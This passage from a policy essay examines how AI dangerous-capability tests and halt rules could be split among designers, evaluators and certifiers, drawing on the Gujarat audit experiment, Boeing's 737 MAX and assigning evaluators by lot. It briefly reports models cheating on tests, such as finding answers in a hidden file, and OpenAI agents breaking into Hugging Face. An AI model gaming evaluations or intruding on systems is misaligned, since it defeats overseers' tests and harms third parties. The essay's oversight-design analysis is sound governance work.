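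Formally separate bodies may also draw on the same people. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies and their contractors. Many evaluators also share social circles and ideas about AI risk with people at those companies. This could make all three bodies too trusting of a developer, or too ready to stop one if the shared idea is that AI is moving too fast.

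### Developers still certify themselves

AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one of their own thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

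Anthropic wrote the threshold, gathered the evidence and declared the result. The declaration shows that a company certifying itself will sometimes announce that it has crossed a threshold. However, an outsider cannot rerun a forecast as they could rerun a test. A halt rule that accepted forecasts could take effect before a dangerous model existed, but it would give the certifier much more discretion than a rule based on measured scores.

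Five days earlier METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also judged that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but readers can see little of the evidence for METR's conclusion.

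A developer that sees a critical review before publication can correct its report, and the final review then makes the original report look better than it was. In March 2026, METR dealt with this by publishing two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). One covered the version of 11 February and the other the revised version of 3 March, and an appendix listed the differences between the reviews. METR told readers to rely on the review of the original. This practice would also suit a halt test, where a certifier could publish its views of both the evaluator's first submission and the corrected one.

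In May 2026 METR did this again for Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field.

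The March review also relied partly on events after the release. METR would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. The certifier of a halt test would not have such evidence, because it has to decide before release. It would also need to know what to do if it found the evidence inadequate, as in the May finding. That finding would mean a halt if the developer bears the burden of proof, even when the certifier suspects that the model is safe, but the model would pass if the burden lies with those who want the halt.

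METR sees a good deal of material that the public does not. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared several items for the May review: the survey questions, an internal review of its report, and some results from its monitoring for acceleration in AI research. METR had also read five passages that the company cut from the public version of an earlier report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement takes little effort and tells readers whether the redactions matter, but METR could hardly have made one about the November assessment.

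### Evidence and verdicts

Kalkar and colleagues have proposed the fullest division of roles so far. They write about independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are licensed outside bodies that check AI systems against set criteria, and they rest the arrangement on four principles:

1. An IVO's findings are evidence, not verdicts. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what follows from them.
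2. Those who set the rules do not apply them. Lawmakers decide which risks need checking and standards bodies decide what to check against, but neither runs evaluations.
3. Those who apply the rules do not police themselves. A separate body licenses the IVOs, reviews their work and penalises bad work.
4. Those who pay for evaluations do not control them. Companies pay into a common fund whose administrator picks the evaluator.

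Separate bodies also handle disputes. If a company refuses to hand over information, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. If the company disputes a finding on technical grounds, a panel of IVOs that had no part in the original work reviews it. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of these bodies do not exist yet.

The principle that findings are evidence fits awkwardly with an automatic halt. A halt rule is attractive because the legislature decides in advance what 51% means, so nobody weighs the result afterwards. If a regulator may treat 51% as one piece of evidence among several, power moves from the evaluator to the regulator and the halt is no longer automatic. A halt rule could keep a limited form of the principle by requiring the certifier to check the evaluator's work against the plan without reconsidering whether 51% is dangerous.

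Design and execution also stay partly joined in this proposal. A standards body sets minimum requirements and approves methods, but each IVO writes its own plan for a particular evaluation, covering the question, the methods and the evidence it needs, and submits that plan as a competing bid for the work. There is a good reason for this, since the people who run tests know best which tests work. The overseers check whether the information the IVO requests is proportionate, and the IVO has to record its plan before testing begins and justify any changes. But an IVO that wanted a low score could still choose a weak set-up and then follow it exactly. A halt test would be safer if one IVO wrote the plan and another carried it out.

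### What two state laws and a federal bill divide

American lawmakers have begun to enact some of this. California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria and application requirements for IVOs. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether they qualify. Developers do not have to use an IVO. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

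The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly outside audits, starting in 2028, of developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models above a set amount of computing. These developers must also publish a framework that includes their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act but does not have to judge whether the thresholds are sensible, so a developer could set one absurdly high and still get a clean audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is small next to the cost of a halt.

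The proposed federal law goes further. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the very largest developers would have to retain a licensed IVO, which would judge whether their safeguards were adequate as well as whether they existed. The table compares the three texts:

| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
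|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the danger thresholds? | Not covered | The developer | The developer, subject to federal minimum requirements |
| Who chooses the methods? | The IVO, when it applies to the state | The auditor, following general auditing standards | The IVO, in a plan that the government approves |
| Who hires the outside body? | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | The developer |
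| Who gets the report? | Not specified | The developer, which sends the state a redacted copy | The developer and the government at the same time |
| Who can order a halt? | Nobody under this law | Nobody under this law | The Secretary of Commerce |

The row on reports shows an important difference. In Illinois the developer receives the audit report, decides what to redact within the limits of the Act, and has 30 days to publish the result. Under the FRONTIER Act the government would get the full report on the same day as the developer, so the developer couldn't see a draft of the official version and then negotiate over the wording. The bill doesn't forbid the IVO and the developer from discussing the findings earlier.

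The FRONTIER Act also separates finding a danger from acting on it. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would have to consult the department's Under Secretary for AI Security, whom they could overrule, and give written reasons. This follows the principle that findings are evidence, and it would leave the decision on a halt to one politician.

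The bill also leaves much to the IVO's judgment, because it defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Deciding whether a cure for a disease is worth a small chance of a mass-casualty attack is a value judgment, yet a private firm that the developer chose and pays would make it first. The government could order a fresh assessment to reproduce the firm's findings. It would also have to revoke the firm's licence if models the firm had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the firm had pointed out the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. The threat of losing its licence should make an IVO stricter, which partly offsets its interest in being hired again.

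None of these texts ties a measured score to an automatic stop, so none is a halt rule. They are still likely to shape one, because whoever writes a halt rule in the next few years will probably look for evaluators among the bodies these laws license.

### Shared data and separate judges in the nuclear test ban

The organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has separated measurement from judgement for decades. Its network, which will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete, detects vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the sea and air, and traces of radioactive material. A data centre in Vienna analyses the signals, filters out events that look natural, and sends both the raw data and its analysis to member states. Under the treaty, those states make the final judgement on what an event was.

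An event in August 1997 shows the advantage of this arrangement. After instruments recorded a small tremor near Russia's Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya, American officials suspected a nuclear test. Seismologists outside the government used data from stations in several countries, including a prototype of the treaty's network, to place the tremor under the Kara Sea, well away from the test site. They concluded that it was probably an earthquake, and in November the CIA withdrew the suspicion. If only one government had held the recordings, its first interpretation might have stood.

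A halt test could copy this by sending the full record of the run to several bodies that could each recalculate the score. A certifier who rounded 49.47% up to 50%, or who accepted ten forbidden strikes, would then have to expect a public correction. Sealed tasks make this harder, but a few trusted bodies could see them under the same secrecy rules as the evaluator.

The comparison is limited because an AI evaluator gets only the model that the developer hands over, whereas vibrations from an explosion reach foreign instruments whether or not the responsible country cooperates. The treaty also offers no model for the hardest part of a halt, which is acting on the result. It has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so, and even if it were in force, no penalty would follow automatically from a reading. States can disagree about an event for months,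 but a halt rule requires one body to give a yes or no within days. The other recipients of the data can therefore expose a bad decision but cannot replace the certifier.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX, the formal separation between manufacturer and certifier failed in practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to manufacturers' employees, who act on the FAA's behalf but are paid by their companies. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016.

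The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly, and 346 people died.

One weakness was that the checkers who acted for the FAA were Boeing employees, who depended on the company for their salaries and promotions. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which a House committee later published, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

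Another weakness was that Boeing gave the FAA incomplete information. Boeing had originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, but did not send the FAA certification documents describing the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it. Key certification engineers, and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need, had approved the earlier design and told the inspector general that they had not known of the change.

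Both weaknesses could appear in AI testing. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to hosting outside evaluators inside their companies with much the same access as employees. These evaluators answer to another organisation, which improves on Boeing's arrangement, and their access is the best protection against a developer that hides a change. But they work every day alongside the people they assess, and the company can decline to renew their contract. In 2020 Congress responded to the crashes by requiring the FAA to approve each of the manufacturers' employees who acts on its behalf, and by forbidding manufacturers to interfere with them. A halt rule could apply both measures to evaluators who work inside a developer's offices.

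Aviation regulators also delegate because manufacturers have knowledge they lack. Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than the FAA's did, just as an AI developer's staff understand how to get the best performance from their model. Complete separation would lose that knowledge. The evaluator can keep it by collecting the developer's advice in writing and trying its suggested settings on the tuning tasks, as long as the developer has no say in which settings count.

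### Which model the evaluator receives

Whenever one body passes work to another, someone has to choose what to pass on. A developer with several versions of a model can supply a weaker one than it uses internally. The registered plan can name the snapshot to be tested, and a hash can confirm that the developer supplied that snapshot, but neither proves that the developer has nothing stronger. The evaluator or the certifier therefore needs a list of every large model the developer has trained, and can check that list against the developer's computing records.

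Models also keep changing after a test, as MCAS did. Kalkar and colleagues would have each finding apply only to the version the IVO examined, so an updated model would need a new review. Taken literally, this would mean a new test for every small correction, so somebody has to decide which changes are large enough to count. Illinois largely leaves this to the developer, whose framework explains how it decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary write the criteria. A halt rule could rely less on judgement, for example by requiring a new test whenever the developer has added 5% to the computing used in training. The 5% figure is arbitrary and would miss changes that make a model much stronger with little extra computing, such as better tools, so the rule would have to list those separately.

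### Time and access

Developers also control how long evaluators have the model and how much of its workings they can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access removes those limits. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying which level, so developers and evaluators are left to negotiate it.

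Time may be the easiest thing for a developer to ration. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the example test, 200 tasks with five attempts each make 1,000 attempts. If each attempt takes eight hours and the developer allows 50 at once, the run takes 160 hours, or nearly seven days, which leaves no time to repair a faulty environment or repeat interrupted attempts. The developer could make the test impossible to finish in time, without refusing anything, by halving the number of simultaneous attempts.

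Control over the infrastructure used in an AI evaluation can matter as much as control over its design. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa and three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. They distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, which includes computers, data and model access. In the African projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. In the joint tests, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but the published records don't show it running any model.

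Adan and colleagues conclude that the African evaluators lacked control as well as resources, and they found a similar division of work in the joint tests, where most members come from high-income countries. These projects were cooperative, and nobody was trying to avoid a halt. In a halt test, a designer who cannot run anything has to trust whoever can, and a developer that supplies the computers can see every task and slow down the work. Separating design from execution therefore calls for an evaluator with its own computers, or at least a neutral host.

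Kalkar and colleagues propose that an IVO should be able to report "insufficient evidence", so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. A halt rule must specify what happens after such a report. If training can continue, the developer has an incentive to delay and withhold help. If training must always stop, an evaluator who wants a halt can demand more access than any company would grant and then report insufficient evidence. One solution is to have an arbitrator rule on each disputed request within a few days. If the developer ignores the ruling, the certifier treats the trigger as reached. If the test failed because the evaluator's equipment broke, the evaluator runs it again.

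### Who interprets an unclear result

A complete record can still support more than one score. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, differed only in how METR counted cheating. If the plan does not cover such a case, the evaluator will be tempted to choose how to score it, and the certifier to accept the result. Letting the certifier choose instead gives the decision to someone who already knows what the score will be.

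The question could go back to the designer, who wrote the plan and has not seen the results. The evaluator would put it in general terms, such as "Does a model solve the task if it finds the answer in a hidden file?", without saying how often this happened or whether it would change the outcome. The designer would answer in writing, the certifier would apply the answer to every attempt, and both the question and answer would become public. A designer could often guess that a question about cheating means a model has cheated, and that a strict answer will lower its score. But the designer would not know whether the score was near the trigger, which would make it much harder to choose the outcome.

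## Assigning evaluators by lot

Dividing a halt test among several bodies does little good if the developer picks them. In most AI testing today, the developer chooses which outside evaluator to invite, often pays for the work, and need not invite the same one again. An evaluator that hopes to be asked back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions it. Drawing lots would take this choice away from the developer. A public body would keep a list of approved evaluators, called an evaluator pool, and draw a name from it for each test.

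### Who picks and pays evaluators now

Since Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to host outside evaluators, each company has picked its own. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consultancy Accenture on 18 September, and the two companies each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. The next day, Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) pointed out that Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, though it would prefer that a common fund or a government pay for them. Neither kind of funding exists yet.

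In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added METR as an evaluator, which now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving four organisations. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

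More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, have funding that continues if those findings embarrass the company, and have no "other significant commercial business" with it. The letter came out on the same day as the Accenture announcement, and Accenture seems to fail that last condition. A consultancy of its size can survive losing one client, so it may depend less on Anthropic than a small non-profit would, but it still has a large business relationship to protect.

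Evaluators that charge no fee can still need the developer's help. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Few non-profits could easily have paid for that much computing themselves.

Credit ratings show how badly this arrangement can fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. If one agency refused a security the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. Investors relied on those grades until the housing market fell and many of the securities lost most of their value. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites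 a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and her colleagues also ran the best experiment on random assignment of auditors, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, often less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing them.

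The researchers took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to have these audits. They left 240 under the old system and put 233, chosen at random, under a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
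3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never competed with the auditors for work at the factories in the study.
4. From the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

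Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of factories under the old system. The legal limit for soot and dust from boilers was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the limit, and 73% as in a narrow band just below it. In the repeat readings, 59% were above the limit and only 19% were in the band. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

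The new system cut these false reports by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still placed 39% of soot and dust readings in the band just below the limit, while 14% of the repeat readings fell there.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. Some of this gap came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear, because the regulator usually cut off a factory's electricity or threatened to close it when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but seldom did either for a small violation.

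A halt rule would impose its full penalty as soon as a model reached the threshold, so evaluators would face the most pressure when testing models close to it.

### What the lot did on its own

The Gujarat results can't isolate the effect of random assignment, because every factory under the new system got the whole package. The researchers had too few factories to test each part separately. They measured the 80% fall in false reports after the accuracy bonus had begun, so that figure reflects all four parts.

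There is some separate evidence for two of the other changes, the bonus and the checks. Reported pollution at factories under the new system fell gradually during the first year, as those factories grew cleaner, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose readings at a factory under the old system had recently been checked also reported more accurately at other such factories, which suggests that the checks had an effect of their own. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and they have no comparable evidence for assignment by lot.

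The case for assigning auditors by lot is therefore mostly theoretical. If a factory can't choose its auditor, auditors can't win work by being known as lenient. But an auditor assigned by lot could still take a bribe, or keep the fee and invent the readings, if nobody checked. Checks would also be weak if factories chose their auditors, because lenient auditors would still attract more clients. Duflo and colleagues regard the parts of the reform as complementary, and a government that copied only the random assignment should not expect Gujarat's results.

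They did show that the new system had not simply attracted more honest auditors. Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit at a factory under the new system than at one under the old. At least in Gujarat, auditors' leniency depended heavily on who chose, paid and checked them. This is encouraging for AI, because evaluators that seem too close to developers might behave differently if someone else chose, paid and checked them.

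A second evaluator could repeat an AI test weeks later on exactly the same model, because a saved snapshot stays the same and a hash can prove it. Pollution auditors lack this advantage, since a factory's emissions may change between an audit and a repeat visit.

The small number of tests is a bigger problem. Gujarat's auditors submitted more than 13,000 readings, so checking one in five soon exposed an inaccurate auditor. If a halt rule led to six tests a year and each had a 20% chance of being checked, there would be a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of no check all year, so a regulator would probably have to repeat every test that could stop a model. The fee would also need to cover thorough elicitation, since an underpaid evaluator could save money by giving the model fewer attempts or less time, which would lower its score.

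### Five evaluators, two of them lenient

Suppose a regulator has approved five evaluators, and two of them are lenient enough to let a dangerous model through. Five is a realistic number, as Kalkar and colleagues mention a pilot scheme in Connecticut that lets the state select up to five independent verification organizations. A developer that can choose its evaluator and knows which two are lenient will always pick one of them. Drawing one by lot selects a lenient evaluator 40% of the time. If the regulator draws two evaluators and either can trigger a halt, the model passes only if both are lenient, which has a 2/5 × 1/4, or 10%, chance of happening.

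These figures depend on who is in the pool:

| Evaluators in the pool | Lenient ones | Chance that a single draw is lenient | Chance that both of two are lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 17% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 33% |

An eligibility rule can shrink the pool from five to three without anyone mentioning leniency. For example, the regulator might require a certain level of computer security or two years of experience with the largest models. If both lenient evaluators meet the requirement and two of the three strict ones do not, the chance of drawing a lenient evaluator rises from 40% to 67%. If two evaluators are drawn, the chance that both are lenient rises from 10% to 33%. The draw is fair in every row of the table, but whoever defines the pool gains much of the power over the choice of evaluator that the developer has lost.

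People already disagree about who belongs in such a pool. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds a lot of work on catastrophic risks. Bak-Coleman (2026) finds in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that names recur on the boards of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations, and traces many of these organisations' growth to the movement's money. Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

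An official could use such ties selectively to exclude evaluators. One who wants fewer halts could exclude evaluators funded by effective altruists, while one who wants more could exclude consultancies that sell services to developers, and either could cite a real conflict of interest. A halt rule can reduce the temptation by requiring the regulator to fix the list of evaluators before anyone knows which model comes next and to publish every application it rejects, with reasons.

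Developers will also ask for the right to reject an evaluator. They should have it when there is a conflict of interest, such as an evaluator that owns shares in a rival. But suppose two of the five evaluators in the pool are lenient. If a developer can reject one unwelcome draw without proof, the regulator has to draw again from the other four, and the chance of getting a lenient evaluator rises from 40% to 70% (40% plus half of the remaining 60%). Settling all objections before the draw is safer, although those objections can also shrink the pool.

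The regulator can easily run the draw so that anyone can check it. It numbers the five evaluators from 0 to 4 and announces that it will use the random number that a public service publishes at noon the next day. NIST, for example, publishes a new random number every minute. The regulator then divides the noon number by five, and the remainder identifies the evaluator.

The developer should have to publish the hash of its snapshot before the draw. Otherwise it could hold back its most capable model until a lenient evaluator was drawn.

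### When strictness becomes luck

Random assignment does not make evaluators agree. In American disability insurance, each state office assigns applicants to its examiners almost at random. All examiners apply the same federal rules, yet some approve a much larger share of applicants than others.

Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand used these differences in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013). They estimated that the decision depended on the examiner for about 23% of applicants. Employment among those applicants would have been 28 percentage points higher if they had not received benefits. The luck of which examiner they got therefore affected both their income and whether they worked.

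An AI developer could be in the same position. Suppose the five evaluators would score the same model at 47%, 49%, 51%, 52% and 54%. With a trigger at 50%, three of the five possible draws would stop the model. This is better than letting the developer choose the evaluator, because it can't arrange the result. But its executives would reasonably ask why a business worth billions of dollars should depend on a draw, and a court might ask the same.

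The halt rule can narrow these differences by fixing the test plan before the draw. If each IVO wrote its own plan, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, the draw would select a test set-up as well as an evaluator, and the result would depend much more on luck.

An AI evaluator might test only two models a year under a halt rule, too few for anyone to tell from its verdicts whether it is lenient. The regulator would need another way to find out, such as giving every evaluator the same model to test.

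### Two laboratories and a control sample

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the global ban on these weapons, keeps a list of designated laboratories. A laboratory must do well in a series of proficiency tests to join the list, and must keep doing well to stay on it. In these tests, the laboratory identifies chemicals in samples that somebody else has prepared.

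The treaty requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any samples that inspectors send away. The organisation's own laboratory adds control samples, some containing a known chemical and some containing none of the chemicals in question, without telling the outside laboratories which samples are controls. If a laboratory misses a chemical that is there, or reports one that isn't, the organisation knows not to trust that laboratory's other results. The head of the organisation chooses the laboratories, not by lot, but the duplicate analysis and control samples deal directly with the disagreements that drawing lots would leave in place.

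A regulator could do much the same with AI by sending two evaluators the new model and two older ones, all under neutral names. One older model would be known to score well above the trigger and the other well below it. These controls are more convincing when the evaluators don't know which models they are, because then the evaluators can't test them with special care.

Disguising a model is harder than disguising a chemical. A model may give its name when asked, and an experienced tester may recognise its style or speed. Testing three models also costs roughly three times as much as testing one. Laboratories usually have a simpler question to answer, because they are looking for particular chemicals. AI evaluators measure a score, and two careful evaluators can easily get 49% and 51% from the same model.

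Controls can also cause public confusion. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Britain in 2018, Russia's foreign minister said a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people. The organisation replied that the laboratory had found a precursor of BZ, which the organisation's own staff had put in a control sample. A regulator testing AI could publish a hash of the list of controls before the test, so that nobody could later dismiss an awkward result by pretending it came from a control.

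The halt rule also has to specify how to combine two results. Letting either evaluator trigger a halt protects well against leniency but makes sampling error more costly. If two honest evaluators each use 200 fresh tasks, the results are as follows:

| Rule | True rate 52%: chance of escaping the halt | True rate 48%: chance of a needless halt |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 26% | 31% |
| Two evaluators, either can trigger a halt | 7% | 52% |
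| Two evaluators, results pooled (400 tasks) | 20% | 23% |

Pooling is better when both evaluators are honest, because it reduces both errors, but worse when one of them is lenient, because a very low score can drag the combined result below 50%. A sensible compromise is to pool the results if they are within, say, 10 percentage points of each other, and otherwise bring in a third evaluator. Two honest evaluators would differ by more than that only about 5% of the time.

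### Too few evaluators to draw from

The most practical objection to a lot is that there may be too few evaluators to draw from. Evaluators specialise, and an organisation good at testing for hacking may know little about dangerous viruses. Kalkar and colleagues would license each IVO only for particular kinds of work, which is sensible but divides the pool. If only two of the five evaluators can test for biological weapons and one of them has a conflict of interest, the other must be assigned without a lot.

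Security requirements shrink the pool further. Evaluators may need to see unreleased models, hazardous biological information or a developer's trade secrets, so a government might require security clearances, which can take months and may exclude foreign staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest personnel vetting, on-site supervision of evaluators and a waiting period before they can take certain other jobs. A large consultancy can afford these measures more easily than a small research group, so strict security rules could leave a pool mostly of firms that also sell services to developers.

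A newly drawn evaluator also has a lot to learn about a developer's systems. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research later had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and they could not query the model involved. An evaluator that had worked there for a year would presumably know which records to ask for. Duflo and colleagues note that financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, and suggest that assignments of more than a year may suit such work better.

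Longer assignments change the risk. Suppose a developer releases six models in a year. With one draw for the whole year, there is a 40% chance that a lenient evaluator tests all six. With a separate draw for each model, the chance that all six get lenient evaluators falls to 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. But the chance that at least one does rises to 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. If a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, frequent draws are no safer unless someone also checks the results.

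A compromise is to separate knowledge of the company from the power to decide. An embedded evaluator could stay with a developer for several years, learn its systems and keep track of its models, while a different evaluator, drawn by lot each time, ran each halt test. The second evaluator could ask the embedded evaluator where to find things, but would calculate the score independently.

Assigning evaluators by lot can also expand the pool over time. New organisations struggle to enter a market in which developers keep hiring the evaluators they know. If every approved evaluator had a real chance of being drawn, more universities and companies might build a team. In the meantime, a government could pay new teams to test older models alongside experienced teams, and approve the new teams once their results were good enough.

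### Rotation and a common fund

Some reformers prefer rotation, in which an evaluator must give up a client after a set time. Rotation limits how close the two can become while leaving the evaluator time to learn the client's systems. But under most rotation rules the client still chooses the replacement, so lenient evaluators stay in demand. Under Gujarat's old system, an audit firm could work at the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could be struck off, yet about 29% of readings were still falsely reported as legal. A regulator could instead assign evaluators in a fixed order, but a developer that knew a lenient one was next could time its test to get that evaluator.

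Kalkar and colleagues propose a common fund that neither companies nor IVOs would have any say in running. Congress or a state legislature would require companies to pay into it in advance, with fees scaled to how much testing their systems need. American drug companies have paid similar fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992. A voluntary fund is less secure. Meta, for example, set up a trust with $130 million for the board that reviews its decisions on removing content, but the board depends on Meta to top it up.

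An allocation committee would then oversee the choice of evaluator. Its members would serve fixed terms, declare any conflict of interest and step aside if they had one. When IVOs bid for the work, the committee would compare prices only among bids that met its standards for skill, security and staffing. If several qualified, the fund would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The company could object to an IVO by documenting a conflict or a missing qualification, but could not pick the replacement. The fund would pay the IVO in stages as it completed the work, and would not pay it more for finding more faults.

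A committee can match an evaluator to the danger in question, which a blind draw from the whole pool can't do. It can also reward good work, whereas evaluators guaranteed a share of the draws might stop improving their methods. But people can lobby a committee over each award, and in such a small field its members will often know the bidders. The two methods could be combined fairly easily by having the committee decide which bids are good enough and then drawing the winner from those by lot, with extra tickets for evaluators that had done well on control models. The committee could still shrink the draw to one bid by rejecting all the others, so a halt rule might require it to approve at least three or explain publicly why it couldn't.

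### Assigned credit ratings

The United States came close to assigning credit rating agencies in this way after the financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board to choose which agency gave a complex security its first rating. The board could have used a lottery or rotation, for example, and would not have asked the bank which agency it preferred. House and Senate negotiators then replaced the board with a study. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) two years to examine the idea, and then required it to set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate in the public interest or to protect investors.

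The SEC's staff published their study in December 2012. The law firm Orrick summarises the three options they examined:

- an assignment system
- changes to an existing programme under which banks share data with agencies they have not hired, so that those agencies can publish ratings of their own
- other ways of paying agencies that would reward accuracy

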